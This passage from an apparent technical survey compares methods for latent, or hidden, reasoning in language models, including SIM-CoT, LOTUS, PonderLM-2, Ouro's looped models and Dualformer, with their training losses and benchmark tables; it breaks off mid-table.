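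Wei and colleagues blame the lack of guidance for individual steps. Coconut learns from the text that follows the latents and CODI from a single position before the answer, so neither tells the model which latent should hold which step. SIM-CoT adds a *decoder*, a second language model that sees only latent $z_k$ and has to write out step $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_\phi\big(s_k \mid z_k\big).$$

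Here $s_k$ is the full text of step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps, and $\phi$ is the decoder's weights. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and the usual loss on the answer. The first latent must now contain enough information for the decoder to write "3×12=36", including the multiplication sign, and the second enough for "36−8=28". The training signal passes through the decoder into the main model. The decoder isn't used at test time, so it doesn't slow the model down.

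This stabilized training with 8 and even 16 latent tokens, and raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the written chain's 42.7%. The benefit to CODI is less certain. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Wei and colleagues report a rise from 52.7% to 56.1%, but the lower figure comes from their own run of CODI. Shen and colleagues had reported 55.6% for the same model, which would leave a gain of half a point. The written chain also scored about 3 points lower in Wei and colleagues' runs, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, SIM-CoT with CODI reached 64.1%, well below the written chain's 71.7%.

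The decoder is a separate set of weights that translates the latents into text, which can look like the main model's own written reasoning. Whether the main model can still write its own chains depends on the underlying method, because CODI continues to train it on written chains and Coconut does not. Wei and colleagues report only latent accuracy for the converted models.

### Refining every step at once

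Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all produce their latents in sequence, so each latent requires another pass, just as a token would. They also fell behind written chains as the models grew. LOTUS, described in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, June 2026), addresses both problems with a looped model. It places $K$ blocks of $c$ latent positions between the question and the answer, one block for each step of the chain. The model then processes all the blocks together, $R$ times. The Llama models use $K=6$ and $c=25$, which makes 150 latent positions, and $R=6$.

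Each loop takes the hidden states from the previous one, adds the latent positions' original input vectors $E$, and runs the result through the whole model again:

$$h^{(t)} = f_\theta\big(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid C\big), \qquad t = 1,\dots,R.$$

$C$ is the stored computation for the question, which the model does only once. Every block takes part in every loop, so a result in one block can influence later blocks during the same loop, and the model can revise every block in the next loop.

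After the last loop, each latent position has to predict one particular token of the written chain. If $T_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of step $i$, and $N$ is the number of chain tokens in the example, the step loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \log p_\theta\big(T_{i,j} \mid h^{(R)}_{i,j}\big).$$

In the pen problem, the first few positions of block 1 have to predict "3", "×", "12", "=" and "36", and those of block 2 have to predict "36−8=28". The loss ignores unused positions, including all of blocks 4 to 6. It uses the model's own output layer, so LOTUS doesn't need a separate decoder. A second loss trains the model to produce the answer from the finished latents:

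$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m=1}^{|A|} \log p_\theta\big(A_m \mid A_{<m},\, Q,\, h^{(R)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $A_m$ is token $m$ of the answer.

Scoring each position separately brings back the 2023 method's difficulty with alternative chains. If "3×12" and "12×3" are equally good, the first and third positions can each split their probability between 3 and 12, and the step loss would not penalise the combination "3×3". The harm is limited because the model never picks tokens at the latent positions and computes the answer from the hidden states themselves. The answer loss favours hidden states that fit together well enough to give the right result.

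LOTUS starts from a model that the researchers had already fine-tuned to write chains. As in Coconut, training then turns one more step into a latent block in each epoch. The number of loops grows with the number of blocks.

### Accuracy across model sizes

The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. It combines results from Fan and colleagues with Wei and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fan and colleagues didn't test LOTUS on that model.

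| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 | – |
| LOTUS with CODI's matching loss | 43.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 | – |

On GPT-2, every latent method here roughly matches the written chain. At 3 billion parameters, CODI with SIM-CoT scores 9 points below the written chain, while LOTUS with the matching loss comes within 1 point. KaVa, another method that refines its latents in parallel, scored 65.7% at that size.

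LOTUS also averaged higher than the written chain on three other sets of arithmetic problems, with 63.9% against 62.1% at 3 billion parameters. Most of that advantage came from simple problems with varied wording. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the GSM8K problems, the written chain still scored higher, with 17.0% against 16.0%.

The one-point gap depends on which written-chain score LOTUS is compared with. The scores in the table match those Wei and colleagues had published, but Shen and colleagues' written chain scored about 3 points higher than Wei and colleagues' at 1 billion parameters. A second experiment gives firmer evidence because Fan and colleagues trained both models themselves. Using the 3-billion-parameter Llama and chains in full sentences, they got 68.1% with LOTUS and 68.4% with the written chain. Both results varied by more than half a point between runs, so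 the two are effectively tied. In the same setting, CODI scored 55.9% and KaVa 60.0%.

### How much time LOTUS saves

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS took 133 milliseconds per problem for its latent steps, compared with 339 for writing the equations. The thinking phase was therefore 2.5 times as fast, or 2.1 times as fast including reading the question and giving the answer. With chains in full sentences, the thinking phase took 141 milliseconds instead of 964, which is 6.9 times as fast. CODI was faster than LOTUS on the equation chains, at 88 milliseconds, but much less accurate.

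LOTUS saves time but not computation. With 150 positions and six loops, it processes about 900 positions, while the written chain it replaces has about 28 tokens. Graphics processors can handle many positions at once, so the extra work adds little time when a chip is working on a single problem, which is how Fan and colleagues measured it. A company serving many users at once has less spare capacity, so the speed advantage could shrink or disappear.

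### Which parts of LOTUS matter

Looping alone accounts for some of the accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter LOTUS model trained with only the answer loss reached 63.3%, already above CODI with SIM-CoT. Adding CODI's matching loss raised that to 64.4%, and adding the step loss instead raised it to 70.0%. In the main results, part of the difference between LOTUS and CODI could come from LOTUS updating every weight, while CODI usually trains only small add-on matrices. Here, the model and the rest of its training were the same, and guidance for each step still added 6 or 7 points.

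Applying the step loss after every loop, instead of only after the last, reduced accuracy to 68.2%. A SIM-CoT-style decoder worked as well as the model's own output layer at 3 billion parameters but much worse on GPT-2, where accuracy was 35.5%. Accuracy rose from 49.7% with one position per block to 67.5% with five.

The number of loops had the largest effect:

| Loops | Trained with this many | Trained with six, stopped early |
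|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Fan and colleagues take the middle column as evidence that the model needs enough loops to refine its latents. The last column suggests that much of the effect instead comes from the difficulty of training a model with few loops. The model trained with three loops got 23.2%, which is worse than answering with no latent steps, but the model trained with six got 55.0% when stopped after three. Both have the same design and do the same amount of computation at test time, so three loops must provide enough depth for at least 55%. Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop lowered its accuracy slightly, to 69.3%, so it hadn't learned a procedure that it could continue on harder problems.

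### Limits of the conversion

LOTUS needs a correct written chain for every training problem, divided into steps that fit into its blocks. Researchers must choose the number of blocks, their width and the number of loops in advance. Full-sentence chains already needed blocks twice as wide. All the tests were on arithmetic word problems, so they don't show whether the method would work on the much longer chains that models write for competition mathematics or programming.

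The theorems about depth still apply, since the number of blocks and loops is fixed. In longer chains, LOTUS writes out any steps after the sixth.

That fallback shows that LOTUS keeps some ability to write steps, but not how much. LOTUS begins as a model that writes complete chains, but once all six latent blocks are in place, about 99% of its training problems have no written steps left. Fan and colleagues tested only the answers that follow the latent blocks, so we don't know whether the converted model could still write the steps of the pen problem from the beginning, or how its accuracy when writing would compare with the 71.5% of a model trained to write. Continuing to train on complete written chains, as CODI does, might preserve the skill.

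## The view that hidden reasoning must be learned in pretraining

The methods in the previous section depend on correct written chains, which are rare outside collections of solved problems. Some researchers prefer to start in pretraining, so that a model learns hidden computation from every token of ordinary text. This requires no written steps, because the model still learns only by predicting the next token.

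Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, argue that developers underuse pretraining data when they leave reasoning to later stages. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PonderLM-2*, argue that written reasoning needs specialised datasets and complicated training, and that the underlying model's abilities limit what it can achieve.

### Pause tokens and early looped models

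Pause tokens, introduced in 2023, are the simplest form of the idea. Like filler, they add positions but no depth. As mentioned in the first section, they helped more consistently when added in pretraining than in fine-tuning, which was early evidence that the timing matters.

Looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, date back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. ALBERT, a 2019 language model, shared weights between layers to save memory. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, can repeat a block of layers 32 times or more before it outputs a token. Researchers call this design *recurrent depth*.

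*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K without written steps. Increasing the repetitions from 4 to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further repetitions didn't help. With a written chain, the model scored 25% on one measure and 38% on another. Pretraining with loops therefore doesn't guarantee much implicit reasoning.

### A latent step before every token

PonderLM-2 takes one latent step before each token it writes, so every token gets two forward passes. Coconut takes latent steps only between a question and its answer, and it learns them from written chains of thought.

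Training this way is hard to parallelize. A model can normally process every position of a training text at once, because all the tokens are known in advance. The latent states aren't, and each one depends on the ones before it, so a text of 2,048 tokens would need 2,048 passes in sequence.

Zeng, Li and colleagues avoid this with *Jacobi iteration*, a standard method that guesses all the unknown values and then refines them together. An ordinary pass provides the first guesses. The method then places each guess after its token,

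$$\mathbf{S}^{k} = [\,e(x_1),\, h_1^{k},\, e(x_2),\, h_2^{k},\, \dots,\, e(x_T),\, h_T^{k}\,],$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the input vector for token $i$ and $h_i^k$ is the guess for its latent state after $k$ rounds. One pass over this longer sequence updates all the guesses at once. After two or three rounds, a final pass predicts the next token from each latent position, and the usual loss applies.

The first latent state depends only on the first token, so it is correct from the start. Each later state can become correct once the one before it is correct, so the states are guaranteed to be exact only after as many rounds as there are tokens. In a 410-million-parameter model, however, each round cut the change between successive guesses to about 35% of its previous size. At that rate, roughly 12% of the initial error remains after two rounds and 4% after three, so the model trains on approximations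 of the latents it will use later.

In the main experiment, the team trained a PonderLM-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of 300 billion tokens. They compared it with Pythia, a family of ordinary models trained on the same data. On nine short tasks, such as predicting the last word of a passage or answering school science questions, PonderLM-2 averaged 58.5%. Pythia averaged 54.1% with 1.4 billion parameters and 57.3% with 2.8 billion.

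The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia does about as much computation per token as PonderLM-2 does in its two passes, so the comparison is fair at test time but not in training. In training, PonderLM-2's first guess takes one ordinary pass. Each of the $K$ rounds takes as much compute as two ordinary passes, as does the final pass, because the sequence is twice as long. The total is equivalent to $3+2K$ ordinary passes, or 8 on average, compared with 2 for the larger Pythia. TinyLlama, a smaller model trained on ten times as much text, is a rough comparison at equal training compute, and it averaged 55.4%.

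None of the nine tasks involves written reasoning, but most need few steps anyway. In a harder test, an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters was pretrained on another 5 billion tokens, either with latent steps or without. Latent steps raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.0% to 12.6% when the model answered directly, and from 24.3% to 32.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, a gain more than three times as large.

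### More latent steps for harder tokens

Most tokens are easy to predict and shouldn't need a latent step. *Pretraining with Token-Level Adaptive Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zeng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining a model that takes the same number of latent steps for every token. Extra steps helped most where the model gave the correct token a low probability. Where the model was already confident, another step sometimes lowered the correct token's probability.

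Their adaptive model therefore has a *router*, a small component that takes each latent state and outputs the probability of continuing. The chance of reaching a given pass is the product of the probabilities before it. If the router outputs 0.9 and then 0.5, the chance is 0.9 for the second pass and 0.45 for the third. The model stops computing for a token once this chance falls below a threshold, then predicts the next token from a weighted average of the states it has computed.

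An extra term in the loss penalises continuing when the model already gives the correct token a high probability. The penalty is proportional to the tenth power of that probability, so a token at 95% gets a weight of 0.60 and one at 50% gets 0.001.

The team also replaced Jacobi iteration with a rule that limits which latent states each state can use. A token's second state, for example, can use the first and second states of earlier tokens, but not their third. The model can then compute every token's first state in parallel, then every token's second state, and so on. Training takes much less compute this way, but a token's early states can't use the deeper states of the tokens before it.

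Both teams trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same 26 billion tokens, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows compute relative to the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model and average accuracy over the nine tasks, in percent.

| Model | Training compute | Compute per token at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4B | 1 | 1 | 47.7 |
| Standard, 2.8B | 2 | 2 | 49.8 |
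| One pause before each token | 2 | 2 | 48.5 |
| Two loops | 2 | 2 | 49.8 |
| PonderLM-2 | 8 | 2 | 52.3 |
| Three pauses before each token | 4 | 4 | 51.0 |
| Four loops | 4 | 4 | 50.9 |
| Adaptive, up to 3 latent steps | 3.4 | Up to 4 | 53.1 |
| Adaptive, up to 5 latent steps | 5.0 | Up to 6 | 54.5 |

The adaptive model with up to three latent steps beat PonderLM-2 with less than half the training compute. Most of the saving came from the parallel rule. Without early stopping, training compute would have been about 4, so the router saved only around 15%. In a 70-million-parameter test model, the average token used about 4.4 of its 5 permitted steps.

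The router seems to allocate latent steps sensibly. On Wikipedia text, the easiest tokens got between zero and one latent step on average, and the hardest got close to the maximum. Names, numbers and important content words tended to get more steps than common function words.

At equal training compute, latent steps help little more than extra parameters do. An adaptive model with 410 million parameters averaged 48.1%, while a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with about the same compute, averaged 47.7%. The smaller model uses much less memory. But the team didn't test either model on problems that need several steps, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately such models do mathematics without written steps.

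### Ouro's loops and exit gate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested pretraining with loops at a much larger scale in their Ouro models. One model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Each runs its whole stack of layers four times per token, for an effective depth of 96 and 192 layers respectively. Both models can predict the next token after any loop, and the team also used these intermediate predictions to test how faithfully the loops reflect the models' reasoning.

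An *exit gate* determines when to stop. After loop $t$, it reads the hidden state and outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of getting that far and then stopping is

$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1}(1-\lambda_j),$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. Suppose that the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three loops. The four exit probabilities are then 0.10, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09. A user sets a threshold, and the model stops once the running total reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, this token would get two loops, and with 0.9 it would get three.

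The gate can't learn from prediction loss alone. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate would shift probability towards them. They would then get more training and improve further, until the gate always chose the fourth. To prevent this, the loss for each token rewards the gate for spreading its probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\log p(t).$$

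Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction loss after loop $t$. The entropy $H$ is largest when all four exits are equally likely, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Versions that favoured early exits ended with a higher training loss.

After pretraining, the team froze the model and trained only the gate. It now learned to continue when another loop lowered the loss by more than a small margin. The target probability of continuing after an improvement $I$ was

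$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The target is close to 1 for a large improvement. For no improvement at all it is still 0.44, so the gate never learns to stop with certainty.

With the trained gate, the model got about 66% of MMLU questions right using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% using four. A much simpler rule, which stops once the hidden state barely changes, came within 1 or 2 points of the gate.

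### Training on 7.7 trillion tokens

Ouro began training with eight loops. During the first 3 trillion tokens, the loss repeatedly spiked and the gradients oscillated, probably because small disturbances grew over so many loops. The team cut the number of loops to four for the rest of training. They also used larger batches and lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05. Partway through pretraining, they created the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers.

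Most of the 7.7 trillion tokens were web text, but a later stage of 1.4 trillion tokens added more mathematics and code. Mid-training then used question-and-answer data from more than 20 datasets, some of it with full chains of thought. Ouro was trained with looping from the beginning, but it was also trained on many written solutions before it was tested.

### Benchmarks with and without written steps

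Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size. How the team ran each test matters for the question of hidden reasoning, because the models wrote out steps on only some of the tests. According to the paper's appendix, the models wrote reasoning steps before answering on MATH-500, GSM8K, BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). On the other four tests below, the models wrote no steps, and the team only compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. Scores are in percent.

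| Test | Written steps | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH | Yes | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| MMLU | No | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | No | 60.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | No | 74.3 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
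| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | No | 72.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

Ouro's large leads are all on tests with written chains. Without written steps, the smaller model trails Qwen3 4B on three of four tests, and the larger one is roughly level with Qwen3 8B on three and behind on MMLU. These results are impressive for models with about a third of the parameters, but they aren't evidence that loops replace written steps.

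The format of the test probably explains part of Ouro's lead on MATH-500. Gemma 3 1B, another small model in the comparison, scored 41% on MATH-500 but 2% on the much easier GSM8K, so some models must have lost points for reasons other than weak mathematical ability. Ouro was also trained on many questions with worked solutions, in a chat format, during mid-training.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) provides a better test of implicit reasoning. It had Ouro answer 200 GSM8K problems with no written steps. Accuracy was 6.5% after one loop, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four. Most of the gain came from the second loop, and the small rise after that could be chance. With written reasoning, Ouro scores about 43% after one loop and 75–77% after two to four. Written steps add more than 50 points even when the model uses all its loops.

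Some of the 23% may also reflect familiarity with the benchmark. On variants of 100 problems with new names and numbers, accuracy rose from 2.8% to only 9.2% over the four loops, compared with a rise from 10% to 18% on the original versions.

Fine-tuned models have scored higher than Ouro on this benchmark without writing out steps. The 1-billion-parameter Llama in the previous section reached about 29% after training on answers alone, and LOTUS reached 57% with the same model. Both were trained on about 385,000 similar problems, so the comparison favours them. Still, on school arithmetic, looped pretraining alone hasn't given Ouro a hidden reasoning ability that fine-tuning can't match.

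### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained small models to find out what loops improve, starting with memory. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters read biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 invented people, seeing each biography 1,000 times. Models that looped four times over the same weights stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, as did models without loops.

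The second experiment tested computation on a small set of known facts. Each problem is a nested arithmetic expression, and the model must immediately give its remainder after division by 23. For example, (3 × 12) + 8 is 44, so the answer is 21. The table shows percent accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

| Design | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
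| 12 layers, no loops | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, no loops | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, no loops | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, no loops | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Every looped model benefits from its extra depth when compared with a model that has the same parameters. The looped models all apply 12 layers in total, as an ordinary 12-layer model does. The ordinary model could learn to repeat the same three layers four times, but it got 35% of the longest expressions right, while the model that had to repeat its layers got 92%. The looped model learned a method that the ordinary one could have represented but didn't learn. These scores are the best of three runs, so they may overstate how reliably this happens.

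In the third experiment, models answered without written steps three-hop questions about 500 invented people. Looped models needed fewer training examples to answer new questions correctly, and learned faster from the same examples. A 24-layer model learned more slowly than a six-layer model looped four times, which used the same amount of computation, although the researchers suspect they hadn't tuned the 24-layer model well enough. Together with the two-hop experiments, this is good evidence that loops make facts easier to combine. But these small models were trained directly on their tasks, so the results show the effect of the design, not of when the training happens.

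The team looked for the same split in Ouro's MMLU scores after one loop and after four. Scores rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% in the global facts category. Other subjects fit the pattern less well. High-school geography rose from 44% to 82%, but abstract algebra only from 27% to 36%.

A looped model's score after one loop is also a poor estimate of how an ordinary model would perform. In one four-loop model, the gate gave the first loop an average probability of 0.04%. The loss weights each loop by that probability, so training barely rewarded good answers from the first loop alone.

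### Loops at equal compute

Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 5.6 billion once. Ouro 1.4B therefore uses more computation per token than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but less memory. By a rough count of parameters, loops and training tokens, Ouro took about 40% as much computation to train, because Qwen3 was trained on more tokens (36 trillion). The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison can't show whether loops use computation efficiently.

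Smaller controlled experiments in the Ouro appendix suggest that looped models have weaker general language ability than ordinary models of the same total depth, which have separate weights for every layer. The ordinary models always scored higher. With four passes through the looped models' stack, the gap in average score was 2.5 points for the largest models and 3.9 for the smallest.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the cost more precisely. They trained models with one, two, four and eight loops and fitted a formula in which looping a block of $N$ parameters $r$ times is worth

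$$r^{\varphi} N$$

separate parameters. If $\varphi$ were 1, a loop would be as good as a new set of layers, and if it were 0, looping would add nothing. They found 0.46, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

However, a model can get better at reasoning without getting better at predicting text. It can predict general text slightly worse because it stores fewer facts, yet be better at combining the facts it has, as in the arithmetic experiment.

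Loops can also use more memory, because the model normally stores separate results from each loop for every earlier token. Ouro can avoid most of this extra memory use while writing its answer by keeping only the last loop's results. This lowered its accuracy by 2 points on MATH-500 and by less than 0.1 points on GSM8K.

### Ouro's written chains and reinforcement learning

Ouro-Thinking, the version built for hard problems, still writes chains of thought. The team made it by fine-tuning on 8.3 million examples, mostly worked solutions in mathematics and programming. The loops then happen within the computation of each written token. With four loops, the smaller model scored 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, above Qwen3 4B's 61.3% but below Qwen3 8B's 73.0%. On the 2025 AIME, both Ouro models scored slightly below Qwen3 4B. Their accuracy on the 2025 problems, in percent, depended heavily on the number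 of loops:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

After the switch from eight loops, both models trained with at most four. A fifth loop raised the smaller model's accuracy slightly, to 47.0%, but both models got worse with six or more. Users can't make the models reason more deeply just by adding loops, and any fixed number of loops still limits the depth of reasoning.

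*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) studied a programming model that runs its layers twice. The extra loop alone brought only single-digit gains on reasoning benchmarks, but combining it with a written chain brought a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because the chain divides a problem into steps and the loop improves the computation within each step. PonderLM-2's larger gain with a chain is consistent with this explanation.

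Reinforcement learning has been harder to combine with loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried two approaches after fine-tuning, and neither improved on the fine-tuned model. Fast text-generation software is built to use the same amount of computation for every token, but the exit gate varies that amount. In the first approach, they ran all four loops, used the gate to work out where the model would have stopped, and updated the model at that point, so the model's answers and the training signal came from different depths. In the second, they fixed the number of loops at four. Training ran smoothly, but accuracy didn't rise, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

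Later results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can help a little. In *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), 100 steps of it raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.15% to 62.32%. The paper attributes the gain's small size partly to sparse feedback, since every token in an answer gets the same credit and problems that the model always or never solves give no feedback.

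Other researchers have changed where the reward is applied. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) spreads it over all the loops instead of only the last, and reports consistently better mathematics results than the standard method under matched conditions. It drops the exit gate and uses a fixed number of loops. *LoopRPT* (2026) moves reinforcement learning into pretraining, arguing that rewards for output tokens suit looped models poorly because much of their computation happens before a token appears.

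### Later looped models and tool calling

*SanSi* (2026) measures more cleanly how many dependent steps each loop adds. In one task, each person in a chain says that another is honest or a liar, and the model must work out whether the last one tells the truth. Training used chains of up to 8 steps. The looped model kept at least 75% accuracy on chains of up to 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four. After the same training, an ordinary model with three times the parameters reached 3 steps, though it did slightly better on a mixed set of other tasks.

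*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) takes the separation of facts and reasoning further. Its model stores knowledge in a shared memory that a few repeatedly applied layers can read from, so it can update its hidden states more often without running the whole stack of layers each time.

Tool calling is a more practical test. The model has to write structured requests to other programs, such as a calculator or a database, and often has to pass the result of one request to the next. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) fine-tuned Ouro and several ordinary models in the same way. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent on three parts of a standard benchmark.

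| Model | One request | Several requests to one tool | Several requests to several tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 91.8 | 67.5 | 55.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 92.3 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.2 | 69.0 | 60.5 |

Ouro scored far higher than Qwen3 on multiple requests, but the fine-tuning seems to have suited Qwen3 badly. The version of Qwen3 4B that its own developers fine-tuned scored 87.5% and 88.5% on the same two parts, above both Ouro models. Llama 3.2 3B, which has no loops, also did slightly better than the smaller Ouro.

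Changing only the number of loops gives stronger evidence. Accuracy generally rose as the same model ran more loops, and the gains were mostly on tasks with several requests. In one example, with one loop, Ouro 1.4B made up a tool and left out the second request. With three loops, it wrote both requests correctly and passed the result of the first to the second.

On NESTful, a benchmark where later requests depend on earlier results, Ouro 2.6B succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 35% for the released version of Qwen3 8B. With the exit gate, Ouro used fewer loops per token and did as well as with four fixed loops. The model writes out each request and can read it back when writing the next, so its reasoning here is not purely implicit.

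### Adding loops to a finished model

Popescu and colleagues also tested two ordinary models, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, that other researchers had converted into looped ones after pretraining. With the same fine-tuning, the looped Llama scored 33% overall on the tool-calling benchmark, compared with 21% for the original. Looping raised OLMo's score only from 39% to 42%. On nested requests, the converted models remained far behind Ouro. Popescu and colleagues suggest that a model may need loops in pretraining to develop hidden states that benefit from them. That is plausible, but Ouro's lead could also come from its larger size and the much stronger base it started from.

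Two other experiments show that a model can learn latent computation after its initial pretraining if the later training includes enough general text. Training the existing Llama model on 5 billion more tokens with PonderLM-2's method raised its average on the nine short tasks from 65.2% to 66.2%, while the same amount of ordinary training left it at 65.2%.

WeChat AI's *Hidden Decoding* used far more data. The method gives each token several positions in the input, each with its own learned vector, and predicts the next token only from the last position. The extra positions work like pause tokens that carry information about the token they belong to. They add no passes, so they don't remove the limit on depth.

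WeChat AI trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a further 187 billion tokens while increasing the number of positions per token from one to eight. Accuracy on MATH reached 61.1%, compared with 56.0% for a baseline trained on 180 billion tokens. In a model with 80 billion parameters, it rose from 60.4% to 71.7%. The gains required roughly eight times the computation, and the vectors for the larger model grew from 6 to 48 billion parameters. The scores almost certainly include written solutions, because they are too high for models of this kind answering without written steps.

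In a smaller experiment, the team trained every position to predict the next token, instead of only the last. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 74.3% to 65.8%, below the 68.7% scored by a model with no extra positions. Ouro, by contrast, trains every loop to predict, although its gate gives the first loop little weight.

These late additions weaken the claim that a model must train with hidden computation from the start of pretraining. They are consistent with the more modest claim that a model needs a large amount of varied text to learn it. None of these experiments separates the effect of timing from the effect of data. That would require training the same looped model twice with equal compute, once with loops from the start and once with loops added at the end.

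## The view that one model should switch between written and hidden steps

Ouro runs its loops for every token but still needs a written chain of thought for hard problems. Some researchers prefer a model that can reason either in writing or in hidden states and uses each where it works best.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, argue that hidden and written steps suit different parts of a problem. A hidden state can hold several possible approaches at once, which may help the model find one that works, while exact algebra and checking go better in writing. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, add a practical reason for written steps, since a model calls outside tools such as a search engine through text. Many questions also need no steps at all, so a model that always writes them wastes time.

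On harder problems, hidden reasoning is much less accurate than written reasoning. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Coconut and with CODI, and it scored 47% and 48% on MATH-500, compared with 81% after ordinary fine-tuning on written chains. They didn't test LOTUS, which roughly matched written chains on school arithmetic, so their results are better evidence against Coconut and CODI than against hidden reasoning in general. A supporter of purely hidden reasoning could also argue that its training methods are still immature.

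A model can choose before it starts whether to write out its steps or answer at once, or it can switch between written and latent steps partway through a problem. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because a model that answers at once takes no latent steps.

### Dualformer's partial traces

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a 15-million-parameter model from scratch to find shortest paths through mazes. Its training examples record how A*, a standard search algorithm, solves a maze. Each lists the positions A* adds as candidates, the positions it has finished examining, and its distance estimates, followed by the shortest path.

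Each time an example comes up in training, the procedure drops a random amount of this trace. It keeps the complete trace 45% of the time and drops all of it 5% of the time. In the remaining 50%, it is equally likely to remove just the finished positions, the finished positions and the costs, or both of these and 30% of the candidates. For the pen problem, this would be like training sometimes on all three equations, sometimes on just 36 and 28, and occasionally on only the answer, 7.

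At test time, a control token at the start of the reply determines whether the model writes a trace or gives the path directly. Without that token, the model picks a mode itself before doing any reasoning, so no partial work has to carry over between modes. The table shows results on the largest mazes (30 by 30).

| Training | Mode | Shortest path found (%) | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
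| Solutions only | Direct | 30.0 | – |
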